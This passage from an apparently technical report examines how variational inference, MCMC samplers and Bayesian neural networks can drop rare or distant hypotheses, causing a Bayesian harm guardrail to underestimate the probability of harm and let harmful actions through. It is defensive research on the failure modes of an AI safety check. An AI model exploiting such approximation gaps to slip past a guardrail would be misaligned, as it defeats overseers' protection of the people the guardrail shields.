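where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The posterior has two peaks, or modes. A proposed action is harmless if θ is below 10 and certain to cause harm if θ is above 10, so the exact probability of harm is 0.1.

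If the family contains only single Gaussians, no member can match both modes. The table compares three members with the exact posterior. Divergences are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Approximation | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 0.105 | 20 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| N(20, 1) | 2.3 | 180 | Almost 1 |
| N(2, 37) | 13 | 1.5 | 0.094 |
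| Exact posterior | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The best Gaussian approximation under reverse KL is very close to N(0, 1). A guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the action under the exact posterior but allow it under this approximation.

Reverse KL is an average over q, so a region where q has almost no probability adds almost nothing to it, however much posterior probability lies there. N(0, 1) matches the larger mode perfectly, so its reverse KL is only −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, all of it from leaving out the smaller mode.

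Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, derive the general formula for a target with two modes that do not overlap. If q covers only one mode, its reverse KL to the target equals its reverse KL to that mode plus −log of the mode's weight. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the same for any number of non-overlapping modes.

The formula implies that the best approximation can change abruptly. If the family fits both modes equally well, the best approximation covers the one with more weight. When the weight of the harmful mode rises from 49% to 51%, the estimated probability of harm then jumps from almost zero to almost one. The best approximation could also cover the smaller mode instead of the larger one, if the family fitted the smaller one much better. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the fit would have to be better by 2.2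 nats.

### What it costs to cover both modes

Minimizing forward KL instead selects the Gaussian with the posterior's mean and variance, N(2, 37). This Gaussian puts the probability of harm at 0.094, close to the exact 0.1. Its density is at least 0.018 times the posterior's at every θ, so it satisfies the multiplicative lower bound with c = 0.018, whereas N(0, 1) does not satisfy the bound for any positive c.

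The drawback is false alarms. N(2, 37) puts about half of its probability on values of θ that together have less than 0.01% of the posterior probability. Suppose a second action causes harm only if θ is between 4 and 16. The exact probability of harm is about 0.003%, but the estimate from N(2, 37) is 36%, so the guardrail would block an action that is almost certainly safe.

Forward KL is also much harder to compute. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro point out in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) that estimating it requires samples from the posterior, which the designer lacks. One substitute is importance sampling, which reweights draws from the current q. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) uses this to train a neural sampler towards forward KL. But reweighting cannot help with a mode that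 the draws never reach. If q is N(0, 1), it takes about 10²³ draws on average to get one value above 10.

Amortised inference can use simulations instead of posterior samples. The designer draws hypotheses from the prior, simulates data from each, and trains a network to predict the hypothesis from the data. This minimises forward KL on average over the simulated data sets. But a hypothesis with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would almost certainly never appear in the simulations.

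Another option is a compromise between the two divergences. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) proposes a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with a mixture of the two. Its forward-KL component encourages coverage, and it stays finite even when the two distributions do not overlap. Staying finite is a weakness for rare hypotheses. The standard version, which weights the two distributions equally, is at most 0.69 times the total variation distance, so dropping a one-in-a-million hypothesis adds less than a millionth to the objective, much as it does with reverse KL.

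### The mean-field approximation

A mean-field approximation treats a model's parameters as independent, so q is a product of separate distributions, one for each parameter. This makes the search much faster, but q cannot represent any correlation between parameters.

A mean-field approximation can lose hypotheses in the tail even when the posterior has only one mode. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian in which two parameters each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so most of the probability lies along a narrow diagonal ridge. A product distribution can't be tilted to match the ridge, and reverse KL heavily penalises probability placed off it, so the best approximation is narrow enough to fit inside. By a formula that Wang and Blei prove, each parameter keeps the right mean but has a variance of only 0.19. The exact posterior gives a 2.3% chance that the first parameter is more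 than two standard deviations above its mean, while the approximation gives the same event a chance of about two in a million, which is ten thousand times too small.

Turner and Sahani's *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (2011) examines time series, where the mean-field approximation severely underestimates variance because each value is usually close to the one before. For example, if a quantity keeps 99% of its deviation from the average at each step and then receives a little random noise, and there are no observations, the approximation gives each value about 1% of its true variance.

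Mean-field approximations also drop modes. Suppose the two modes are at (0, 0) and (20, 20), again with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A product distribution that gave each coordinate a 10% chance of being near 20 would put 9% of its probability near (0, 20) and another 9% near (20, 0), where the posterior has almost none. Its reverse KL would be about 34 nats, compared with 0.105 for a distribution that drops the smaller mode.

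Sheng and colleagues proved that this happens whenever two modes are far enough apart along at least two coordinates. Every optimal mean-field approximation then puts nearly all its probability on one of them, whatever algorithm finds it. In this example, their bound limits the other mode to at most 0.006% of the probability. They suggest rotating the coordinates as part of the fit. After a 45-degree rotation, the two modes differ along only one coordinate, so a product distribution can represent both. They leave a general solution for more than two modes to future work.

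### Consistency in the limit

Despite these errors, Wang and Blei proved that variational approximations can converge to the truth as data accumulate. Their theorem covers models with a fixed number of main parameters, although each observation may also have hidden variables of its own. It has three main conditions:

1. The prior density is continuous and positive near the true parameter value.
2. As in Schwartz's theorem, statistical tests can separate the true value from all values more than any given distance away.
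3. Near the true value, the log-likelihood, after the variational treatment of the hidden variables, approaches a quadratic curve, as it would for a Gaussian.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, the approximation converges to a single point at the true value. A distribution concentrated on one point is a product distribution, so the mean-field restriction introduces no error in the limit. The approximation's variances can still be too small before it converges.

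The theorem does not protect a minority hypothesis when data are finite. Suppose the true value of θ is 20, and each new observation favours the second mode by two to one without changing the shape of either mode. The exact probability of harm rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64% after four observations. A system that finds the best single Gaussian after each observation would report almost zero for the first three, then almost 100% after the fourth. It reaches the right answer, consistent with the theorem, but a guardrail with a 5% threshold would have allowed the harmful action until the fourth observation.

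A system that kept N(0, 1) as its prior for later data would do much worse. If each observation favoured all values above 10 by two to one, the system would need 77 observations before harm became more likely than not, even if it updated exactly from then on.

The theorem never guarantees that an approximation will keep the cautious copy in Cohen and Hutter's proof, because no test can distinguish the copy from the truth before the catastrophe. A variational approximation can drop the copy at any time with a negligible increase in reverse KL.

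### Collapse in families that could represent both modes

A designer could use a richer family, such as mixtures of two Gaussians, which can match the example posterior exactly, with a reverse KL of zero. But an algorithm still has to find the right mixture, usually by gradient descent, which improves the parameters in small steps. Near θ = 0, the second mode contributes only about 10⁻⁸⁸ of the posterior density, so if both components of q start there, the gradient carries almost no information about the second mode. Mode collapse can result, meaning that the approximation ends up covering only some of the modes.

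Soletskyi and colleagues studied the problem with a target made of two Gaussians, each at a distance R from the centre. They approximated it with a mixture of two Gaussians and found that the mixture could collapse in two ways. Either both components moved to the same mode, or one settled on a mode while the other's weight shrank towards zero. Collapse occurred even when they fixed the weights at the correct values and trained only the means, provided R exceeded a critical value.

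The distance also affected how long a shrinking component took to recover. In a test with 10 dimensions, the mixture soon found both modes when R was 1, took much longer when R was 1.9, and collapsed when R was 2.5. The estimated delay grows roughly as exp(R²).

They found similar behaviour in normalizing flows, which pass samples from a simple distribution through invertible neural-network layers. In two dimensions, a flow covered both modes when R was 2.5 but could collapse when R was 3.1, although the smaller mode had a third of the probability. The critical distance fell with more dimensions. When the starting distribution had two peaks, some random initializations avoided collapse at every distance tested, so training several times can help.

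Restarts can also help with single Gaussians if the designer combines the runs correctly. One run might find N(0, 1) and another N(20, 1). The exponentials of their ELBOs are in the ratio 9 to 1, so a mixture with those weights recovers the posterior. Keeping only the run with the highest ELBO would discard the harmful mode. But at least one run has to start close enough to each mode, which becomes less likely in high dimensions.

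Annealing can make distant modes easier to find. The algorithm first fits q to the posterior raised to a power β below 1, which flattens it, then gradually increases β to 1. With β at 0.1, the second mode's share in the example rises from 10% to 45%. A mode of the same shape with a probability of one in a million would have a share of 20%.

*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) tested this in 512 dimensions, with R = 3 and a weight of 0.8 on the larger mode. Without annealing, both components of q ended on the same mode, even when they started wide enough to cover both. Annealing from a temperature (1/β) of 90 recovered both modes. Runs from 100 random starts at each setting showed that the temperature has to stay above R² for long enough. If it starts too low, the components collapse, and if it starts higher, the cooling has to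 take longer. A designer looking for an unknown mode does not know R, so cannot be sure that a schedule starts hot enough or cools slowly enough.

Variational boosting (Andrew Miller, Nicholas Foti and Ryan Adams, 2017) builds a mixture by adding components. Adding the second mode in the example would raise the ELBO by 0.105 nats. If the designer stopped adding components when the improvement fell below 0.01 nats, a mode with less than about 1% of the posterior would improve the ELBO too little to be added.

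### What the benchmarks measure

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared a dozen samplers using a coverage score, which is 0 if all the samples fall in one mode and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the modes. Two of the targets were distributions over small images, one of handwritten digits with 196 pixels and the other of clothing with 784. Each of these two targets had ten modes, one for each class of image.

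| Method | Coverage, digits | Coverage, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Normalizing flow with annealed importance sampling | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Denoising diffusion sampler | 0.82 | 0.62 |

A diffusion sampler starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards the target, using a neural network to choose the direction. The diffusion samplers covered more of the clothing modes than the other methods, but Blessing and colleagues report that every method either collapsed or produced poor samples on that target.

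Another target was a mixture of 40 equally likely Gaussians. In two dimensions, every method except mean-field covered all the modes. In 50 dimensions, only the diffusion samplers avoided collapse, but the method with the best ELBO had lost most of the modes. The mean-field approximation came within 3.69 nats of the maximum, which is log 40, the gap that results from keeping one mode out of 40. The diffusion samplers were between 13 and 185 nats below the maximum, partly because their version of the bound is looser.

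In *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets*, Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié (2025) tested whether samplers give each mode the right weight. Their target had two modes with weights of two thirds and one third, and they varied the distance between the modes and the number of dimensions. For each setting, they made 48 estimates, each from 8,192 samples. Single Gaussians always collapsed. Normalizing flows avoided collapse only when the modes nearly touched and there were few dimensions. A denoising diffusion sampler did well in the easiest cases but got worse as distance and dimension increased together. Methods that estimated each step by Monte Carlo sampling instead of training a network did better. These conditions were favourable, because they tuned every method using samples from the true target, which a designer would not have.

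More recent work also finds that coverage depends heavily on the details of the sampler and its training. In *A Unified Framework for Data-Free One-Step Sampling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), a badly tuned sampler trained with reverse KL covered three of a mixture's 40 modes. In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026), a trained diffusion model successfully reproduced the weights of two widely separated modes, but such models normally learn from samples of the target. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) notes that without those samples, a diffusion sampler can collapse severely unless its network has the slope of the target's log-density built in. The sampler's errors are also hard to correct by reweighting, because it does not provide an exact density for its samples.

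In these comparisons, Grenioux and colleagues' smaller missing mode had a third of the probability, and each mode in the 40-part mixture had 2.5%. Good coverage of modes this large is weak evidence that a sampler would keep a hypothesis with a posterior probability of one in a million. Even a perfect sampler would miss such a hypothesis in more than 99% of batches of 8,192 samples, so a benchmark of this size could not distinguish a sampler that keeps it from one that has lost it.

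## Do Markov chain samplers reach every supported hypothesis in usable time?

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses a random walk through the hypotheses to sample from the posterior itself rather than from a simpler distribution. The walk preserves full support in the limit, but a run of a million steps may visit only a small part of what the prior supports.

### How Metropolis–Hastings works

Many MCMC methods are versions of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Yang, Wainwright and Jordan (2015), in *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, break it into three steps, which the sampler repeats:

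1. List the neighbours of the current hypothesis h, for example all the hypotheses that differ from it in one detail.
2. Pick a neighbour h′ at random.
3. Divide the posterior probability of h′ by that of h. If the ratio is at least one, move to h′. If it is less than one, move with that probability, and otherwise stay at h.

If the sampler is not equally likely to propose h′ from h and h from h′, the third step adjusts the ratio to compensate. The sum in Bayes' rule, which makes exact inference infeasible, cancels out of the ratio, so the sampler needs only the prior and likelihood of the two hypotheses.

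Suppose two hypotheses have posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2, and each is the other's only neighbour. At each step, the sampler leaves the first with probability 0.25 (0.2 divided by 0.8) and always leaves the second. If it has a 0.8 chance of being at the first, the chance that it moves from the first to the second is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the chance of the reverse move is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. These chances are equal, so the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

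Statisticians call this property detailed balance, and Metropolis–Hastings has it for every pair of hypotheses. If the sampler can also get from any supported hypothesis to any other in one or more moves, and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, its distribution converges to the posterior. With a countable class, the sampler would visit every supported hypothesis infinitely often if it ran forever.

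### What a finite run can miss

The usual estimate of a hypothesis's posterior probability is the share of steps the sampler spent on that hypothesis. A hypothesis the sampler never visited therefore has an estimated probability of zero, whatever its exact posterior probability.

The mixing time is the number of steps a sampler needs, from the worst starting point, to bring its distribution within a chosen total variation distance of the posterior. With a tolerance of 1/4, a sampler could count as mixed while ignoring a group of hypotheses with 20% of the posterior. Štefankovič and Vigoda (2010) note in *Fast Convergence of MCMC Algorithms for Phylogenetic Reconstruction with Homogeneous Data* that if a sampler comes within about 0.18 of the posterior in τ steps, it comes within a tighter tolerance δ after τ · ln(1/δ) steps. Reaching the guardrail's floor of 8 × 10⁻³³ therefore takes only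 74 times as many steps as reaching 0.18.

However, this distance concerns the probability that the sampler is at each hypothesis, while a run shows only which hypotheses the sampler visited. Even a well-mixed run can miss a rare hypothesis, just as independent draws from the exact posterior can.

The algorithm has to calculate prior times likelihood for every hypothesis it proposes, so a designer could have the system record these numbers and use them as weights. A hypothesis would then get the correct weight relative to the others on record after one visit, or even one rejected proposal. The important quantity for such a system is the hitting time, the number of steps before the sampler first reaches a given hypothesis or group.

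The hitting time can still be enormous for the cautious copy in Cohen and Hutter's proof. Suppose the hypotheses are programs, and the copy is the true program plus 100 bits of code that recognise the catastrophe. A move that adds 100 random bits has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing that exact code. Adding the bits one at a time doesn't obviously help, because partial versions fit the data no better and so don't guide the sampler towards the full code.

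### Crossing the gap between two modes

A sampler can also miss a hypothesis with substantial posterior probability. Suppose the posterior over one number is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1. If their centres are 10 apart, the density midway between them is about 7 × 10⁻⁶ of the density at either peak. If they are 20 apart, it is about 4 × 10⁻²².

A sampler that takes small steps has to pass through this gap. Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022), in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors*, use a standard argument to bound how long this takes. Let S be the region on the starting side and W a strip in the middle that is too wide to jump over. The sampler starts at a random point in S, drawn from the posterior restricted to S, so its probability of being in any region is at most 1/P(S) times the region's posterior probability. This remains true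 after each step, because the steps leave the posterior unchanged. The chance of being in W at any particular step is therefore at most P(W)/P(S), and the chance of entering W within k steps is at most

k · P(W) / P(S)

The table applies this bound to steps no longer than 1 and a strip of width 1.

| Distance between modes | Chance of crossing in 1,000 steps | Steps for a 50% chance of crossing |
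|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 0.7% | At least 74,000 |
| 20 | At most 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | At least 2 × 10²⁰ |

At a billion steps per second, 2 × 10²⁰ steps would take more than 6,000 years. The gap is equally deep in the earlier variational inference example, where a harmful mode with 10% of the posterior is 20 standard deviations from a harmless one. A sampler that starts in the harmless mode has at most about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of reaching the harmful one in a million steps, so it would almost certainly estimate the probability of harm as zero, much as the best single Gaussian does.

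In one dimension, the sampler could propose longer jumps. But in 50 dimensions, a jump of length 10 in a random direction typically lands where the density is about 10²² times lower, so the sampler rejects it.

Whether a sampler reaches a hypothesis also depends on which edits it can make in one step. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail needs to keep both the hypothesis that harm has *occurred* and the hypothesis that harm has been *recorded*. If a single edit turns one into the other, the sampler can move directly between them. If it takes several edits, and the intermediate hypotheses fit the data badly, the sampler may find one and never reach the other, even though both fit equally well.

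More data usually deepens such gaps. A mode's standard deviation tends to shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so quadrupling the data can take two modes from 10 to 20 standard deviations apart. More data can therefore trap the sampler in one mode even as it makes the exact posterior more informative.

### Fifteen trees and an exponential wait

Biologists use MCMC to infer phylogenetic trees, which show how species descended from common ancestors. Mossel and Vigoda proved in *Limitations of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian Inference of phylogeny* (2006) that several popular samplers can fail with only five species and 15 possible tree shapes.

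In their example, each position in the DNA sequences evolved along one of two trees, with equal probability. This can happen in practice because different genes may have different histories. The model assumes a single tree, so the true hypothesis is outside the class. Each of the two generating trees fits the data better than any of the other 13, and no single move leads from one to the other, even for a type of move that connects each tree to 12 of the other 14. Every additional DNA position makes the intermediate trees less probable on average, so the mixing time grows exponentially with sequence length.

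A broad prior doesn't prevent this slow mixing. Mossel and Vigoda's theorem covers any prior whose density stays above some positive constant ε for all trees with short branches, which includes the priors biologists commonly use. The lower bound on the mixing time is c · ε · exp(cN) for N positions and some constant c > 0, so the prior matters much less than the amount of data. A run that starts near the less probable of the two trees can stay there and give that tree a probability close to 1. The number of trees doesn't cause the slow mixing, since a computer could check all 15 one by one.

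*Phylogeny of Mixture Models* analyses another five-species mixture whose likelihood has separate local peaks, this time with two trees of the same shape but different branch lengths. By contrast, Štefankovič and Vigoda proved that a sampler mixes within 50n steps for n species when all the data come from a single tree with very short branches. The likelihood then has no local peaks to trap the sampler. Realizability may therefore help the sampler as well as the safety proof, although the amount of data this result requires can grow exponentially with the number of species.

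### Regression trees

Samplers can also mix slowly when the model can represent the truth. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) puts a broad prior on functions and predicts by adding up the outputs of many small regression trees. Each tree splits the data into groups using tests such as "Is feature 3 above 2?" and predicts a fixed number for each final group, or leaf. BART's exact posterior concentrates around the true function at the best possible rate under a range of assumptions.

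The sampler starts with trees that have no splits and changes them one at a time. It can grow a tree by splitting a leaf, prune it by merging two leaves, change a question, or swap two questions. In *On the Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, Tan, Ronen and colleagues (2026) analysed a slightly modified version for features that take finitely many values. They measured the time to reach the best sets of trees, which fit the true function with no unnecessary complexity and together hold nearly all the posterior probability. Different sets of trees can represent the same function, so missing some of them may be harmless, but missing all of the best ones is more serious.

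| Setting | Time to reach the best sets, for n observations |
|---|---|
| The true function is a sum of functions of at least two separate, independent features, with at least as many functions as BART has trees | At least of order √n |
| Two features matter only in combination, and the sampler can't change questions | At least of order √n |
| A single tree that can only grow and prune, with a misleading first question available | Exponential in n |

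In the first setting, the theorem allows limited excess complexity in the target. The sampler can get stuck on trees that fit the function perfectly but have too many leaves. Every move away from these trees either removes a split needed for the fit or adds an unnecessary one. An extra split lowers the posterior by a factor of about √n, so escape takes correspondingly long. This factor is only 100 when n is 10,000, but users rarely increase the number of steps as they collect more data.

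A hazard that arises when exactly one of two valves is open is an example of the second setting. If each valve is open half the time, independently of the other, neither valve alone predicts the hazard. Until the sampler has run for around √n steps, every set of trees it can reach has a systematic error, so its predictions stay wrong however much data it has.

In the exponential case, undoing a misleading first question requires pruning all the useful questions below it. For example, suppose two features are independent and each is equally likely to be low or high. The outcome is 0 if the first feature is low, 1 if only the first is high and 2 if both are high, plus noise with variance one. The best tree starts with a question about the first feature, but a question about the second also improves the fit. By Tan and colleagues' formula, once the number of observations is large, the expected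 time grows at least tenfold for about every seven added.

They also prove that three modifications reduce or remove the growth with n when the true function is a sum of single-feature functions:

- **More trees.** The sampler can build a better arrangement with spare trees before dismantling the old one. The theorem requires at least twice as many trees as there are possible tree structures. With five yes-or-no features, that is about 6 × 10¹¹ trees, compared with a usual default of 200, although Tan and colleagues did not look for the smallest sufficient number.
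- **Longer moves.** The sampler combines enough small changes into each proposal to reach any set of trees from any other.
- **A higher temperature.** The sampler raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, where T grows at least as fast as some positive power of log n. The mixing time then grows more slowly than any power of n.

The first two make the mixing time independent of n. But Tan and colleagues warn that all three could make the mixing time depend more heavily on other quantities, such as the number of features, so a modified sampler could be slower on a given data set.

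Raising the temperature T changes the posterior that the sampler targets, but the lower bound on the true hypothesis h* still holds if the designer fixes T in advance. Under h*, the expected value of (P(z | h)/P(z | h*))^(1/T) for a new observation z is at most one when T is at least 1. The inverse of the tempered posterior on h* is therefore still a supermartingale that starts at 1/P(h*), and Ville's inequality gives the same lower bound, δ · P(h*). Tempering also leaves the ratio of posterior weight between a cautious copy and the true hypothesis unchanged, because they have the same likelihood. However, tempering slows learning. With T = 3, rejecting a hypothesis takes three times as much evidence, so the credible set stays larger for longer.

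Tan and colleagues also ran the standard sampler on four real and two synthetic data sets of up to 10,000 observations. Separate runs disagreed more as the data sets grew. Higher temperatures and more trees reduced the disagreement, and higher temperatures also made the uncertainty estimates more accurate. Starting from trees that another algorithm had fitted could increase the disagreement, which suggests the runs were stuck near different peaks.

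Poor mixing does not always harm average predictions. *Parallel Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (Pratola, Chipman and colleagues, 2013) found that BART gave extremely similar fits whether its sampler could only grow and prune trees or could use all four moves, whereas results for a single tree could vary dramatically between random seeds. This is reassuring for a system that averages over hypotheses, but less so for a guardrail that depends on finding the most alarming credible hypothesis.

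### A cold start with only one mode

A sampler can also fail when the posterior has a single peak. Bandeira and colleagues constructed regression problems with Gaussian process priors, which statisticians use to learn functions without assuming a particular formula. In these problems, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of observations, N. The posterior density rises steadily towards the truth, and almost all of the posterior probability lies near it. Yet from some starting points, a sampler with small steps needs time exponential in N to get there.

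High-dimensional volume can keep a sampler from reaching hypotheses near the truth. In D dimensions, halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2ᴰ, about 10³⁰ when D is 100. Individual hypotheses far from the truth are less probable than those near it, but they are so numerous that the starting region can hold exponentially more posterior probability than the shell just inside it. The inequality for crossing a gap then applies to that shell, even though each step inward leads to a more probable hypothesis.

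For one of the priors studied, the sampler needs at least exp(N/2) steps if long steps are rare enough. With N = 100 observations, this would be about 5 × 10²¹ steps, if the bound already holds at that size. The result covers two common methods, including one that uses the slope of the posterior to guide its steps. In this case the sampler misses nearly the whole posterior, so it can miss h* even when h* is the best-supported hypothesis.

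Bandeira and colleagues chose the regression problems to show that this can happen, so it may not happen in most applications. For several practical problems, researchers have proved that samplers mix in polynomial time if they start close enough to the truth. The new examples suggest that starting close is essential. Researchers do not yet know whether samplers that make larger moves could avoid the problem.

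### Faster mixing with less support

In variable selection, a statistician wants to know which of p possible predictors affect an outcome. Each hypothesis is a subset of the predictors, so there are 2ᵖ hypotheses. Yang and colleagues study a sampler that adds a predictor, removes one, or swaps one for another at each step. Their prior favours small subsets.

They prove that under certain conditions the exact posterior concentrates on the right subset, even if the prior allows subsets of every size. They also give an example that meets these conditions but in which the mixing time grows exponentially with p. Fast mixing, they conclude, requires a limit s₀ on the size of the subsets. With this limit, and with effects that are all strong or all very weak, the mixing time is at most roughly proportional to

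p · s₀² · (n + s₀) · log p

The limit removes full support because it gives every larger subset a prior of zero. In simulations with 1,000 predictors, Yang and colleagues set s₀ to 100, which leaves about one subset in 10¹⁶¹ with a nonzero prior. They describe the excluded subsets as unrealistically large, and the original prior would have given them very little weight anyway. Excluding them is sensible for a statistician, but a safety proof would need an argument that h* is not one of them.

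More data can also help the sampler. In the simulations with correlated predictors and effects of intermediate strength, runs from different starting points often failed to agree when there were 500 observations but converged quickly when there were 1,000.

Better moves can also speed up mixing. The sampler in *Dimension-free Mixing for High-dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (2021) calculates the posterior probabilities of neighbouring subsets before proposing one. Under the assumptions of Yang and colleagues, its mixing time does not depend on the number of predictors. For single regression trees, Tan and colleagues report a similar improvement by Jungeum Kim and Veronika Ročková (2025), who reduced an exponential mixing time to one that grows at most linearly in n. Their sampler made larger moves, but they also restricted where the tree could split, so part of the gain again came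 from a smaller class of trees.

### Parallel chains, informed starts and tempering

Running several chains from different starting points is the simplest way to look for separate modes. As with restarts in variational inference, this finds a mode only if at least one chain starts at a point that leads to it. If 1% of starting points do, about 300 chains give a 95% chance of finding the mode. But if the chains can't cross between modes, the share of chains that end up in each mode depends on where they started, not on the mode's posterior probability.

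A chain can avoid the search if someone already knows roughly where to start it. Yang and colleagues point out that the true model would be an ideal but impractical starting point. A safety designer could instead start chains at hypotheses that seem particularly worrying, such as the one that distinguishes harm from the record of harm. This would put those hypotheses in the system's records, but it would not help with dangers nobody has thought of.

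Tempering helps a chain find distant modes by itself. Parallel tempering runs one chain at each of several temperatures T, sampling from the posterior raised to the power 1/T. For the two modes 20 standard deviations apart, a temperature of 10 raises the density midway between them from 4 × 10⁻²² of the peak to 0.7%, so the hot chain can cross easily. Chains at neighbouring temperatures occasionally swap hypotheses, under an acceptance rule that keeps the exact posterior as the target of the chain at temperature 1. Simulated tempering instead uses a single chain that changes temperature.

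As with annealing, the designer must choose the top temperature without knowing how far apart the modes are. Parallel tempering also needs enough intermediate temperatures for swaps to succeed. Simulated tempering needs an estimate of the total weight at each temperature, or the chain may spend almost all its time at one temperature.

Even with good settings, tempering can fail. *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) examines when the two methods mix quickly, and a companion paper by the same authors from that year gives conditions under which both mix slowly. They can mix slowly when modes have different widths. Suppose two distant modes in 50 dimensions each have half of the posterior, but one is half as wide in every direction. At temperature T, the narrow mode's weight relative to the wide one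 is 0.5 raised to the power 50 · (1 − 1/T). At a temperature of 10, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the hot chain almost never finds the narrow mode. At temperatures low enough for the narrow mode to have substantial weight, the chain can't cross the gap between the modes.

If the designer tempers only the likelihood, as Tan and colleagues do, a very hot chain samples almost directly from the prior. This removes any gaps that the data created, but also any guidance from the data, so the hot chain would almost never reach a hypothesis with a very small prior probability.

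## Do neural networks keep the support their priors are said to have?

A neural network's weights are adjustable numbers that determine the function it computes from inputs to outputs, so each setting of the weights represents a hypothesis. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over these settings instead of choosing a single setting. Designers usually give every weight a Gaussian prior, which has positive density at every value. This provides full support over weight settings, but a safety proof needs support over functions, because the functions make the predictions.

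### From weights to functions

A prior over weights induces a function-space prior, the distribution over functions that results from drawing the weights at random. Many weight settings can give the same function. For example, reordering the hidden units (the nodes between input and output) does not change the function, and 100 hidden units have about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. The prior probability of a group of functions is the total prior probability of the weight settings that produce them.

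Small changes to a network's weights change the function it computes only slightly on any bounded range of inputs. A Gaussian prior over the weights therefore gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every function the network can compute. It gives zero probability to small enough neighbourhoods of any function the network cannot approximate.

Such gaps are compatible with the universal approximation theorems, which several mathematicians proved around 1990. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, the theorems guarantee that some network with enough hidden units comes within that tolerance. The number of units needed depends on the function, so any fixed network may be too narrow for some functions.

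A ReLU, a common type of hidden unit, outputs zero for negative signals and passes on positive ones unchanged. If a network has one input and a single layer of 10 hidden ReLUs, the graph of its output has at most 11 straight segments. If the true function zigzags between 0 and 1 in 20 segments, any continuous function that stays less than 0.5 away from it everywhere must cross the level 0.5 at least 20 times. The network's output can cross that level at most 11 times, once per segment, so the prior gives probability zero to the whole set of functions that stay this close to the truth.

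A designer could restore support by also putting a prior on the width, with probability 1/2 on one hidden unit, 1/4 on two, and so on. But a computer has to stop at some width, so the truncation problem returns. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a suitably scaled prior approaches a Gaussian process as the width goes to infinity. Such a process can support every continuous function, but this property does not carry over to the finite networks people train.

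### Support with almost no probability

In 2020, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov distinguished a model's support from its inductive biases, the way it spreads prior probability over what it supports. They argued that a model generalises well when its support is wide and its biases favour the kinds of solution real problems tend to have. This is a good argument for flexible networks when the aim is accurate prediction on average. But a safety bound also depends on how much probability the prior gives to one particular function, which may be unusual.

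That probability can be extremely small. Suppose a network with 100 hidden units represents a hazard correctly only if each of its 1,000 weights falls in a range that holds 10% of that weight's prior. The probability is then 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and counting every ordering of the hidden units raises it to at most about 10⁻⁸⁴². If the guardrail from the earlier sections treated these settings as a single hypothesis, α would have to be below 10⁻⁸⁴⁴ for a 1% chance of failure. The true probability could be higher because quite different settings might also represent the hazard, but nobody knows how to add up their contributions.

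### When the divergence between functions is infinite

A designer might prefer to state the prior directly over functions, for example as a Gaussian process, and then fit a network to the posterior by minimising reverse KL. David Burt and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for a wide class of approximations, this objective is infinite for every setting of the parameters, so an algorithm cannot use it to choose between settings.

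The small ReLU network shows why. It has 31 adjustable numbers (10 input weights, 10 thresholds, 10 output weights and a constant), so its outputs at 32 different inputs lie on a surface of at most 31 dimensions in a 32-dimensional space. A typical Gaussian process gives that surface probability zero, as a uniform distribution over a cube does to an infinitely thin sheet inside it. The network gives the surface probability one, and reverse KL is infinite whenever q gives positive probability to something the posterior excludes.

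Forward KL is infinite too, because the posterior lies entirely off the surface, where the network has no probability. No positive c satisfies the multiplicative lower bound. The network's predictions may still be close to the exact ones, just as discrete draws from a Dirichlet process can approximate a continuous distribution. An algorithm that compares outputs at only 20 inputs may also return a finite divergence, which hides the problem.

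One way later methods avoid an infinite divergence is to use the same network architecture for the prior and the approximation, as Tim Rudner and colleagues (2022) did. The divergence between the two distributions over functions is then no larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights, which is finite for Gaussians. But the prior now supports only functions that architecture can compute, so the objective is finite partly because the prior is narrower.

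The other way is to change the measure of distance. Veit Wild and colleagues (2022) used a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, and Tristan Cinquin and Robert Bamler (2024) used a regularised form of KL. These measures can stay finite even when the two distributions do not overlap. A designer can therefore keep the wider prior, but a finite value no longer shows that the approximation has kept everything the prior supports.

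### Mean-field networks

Many early Bayesian neural networks used a mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent. Andrew Foong and colleagues proved in 2020 that such a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can be unable to express uncertainty in the region between two clusters of data.

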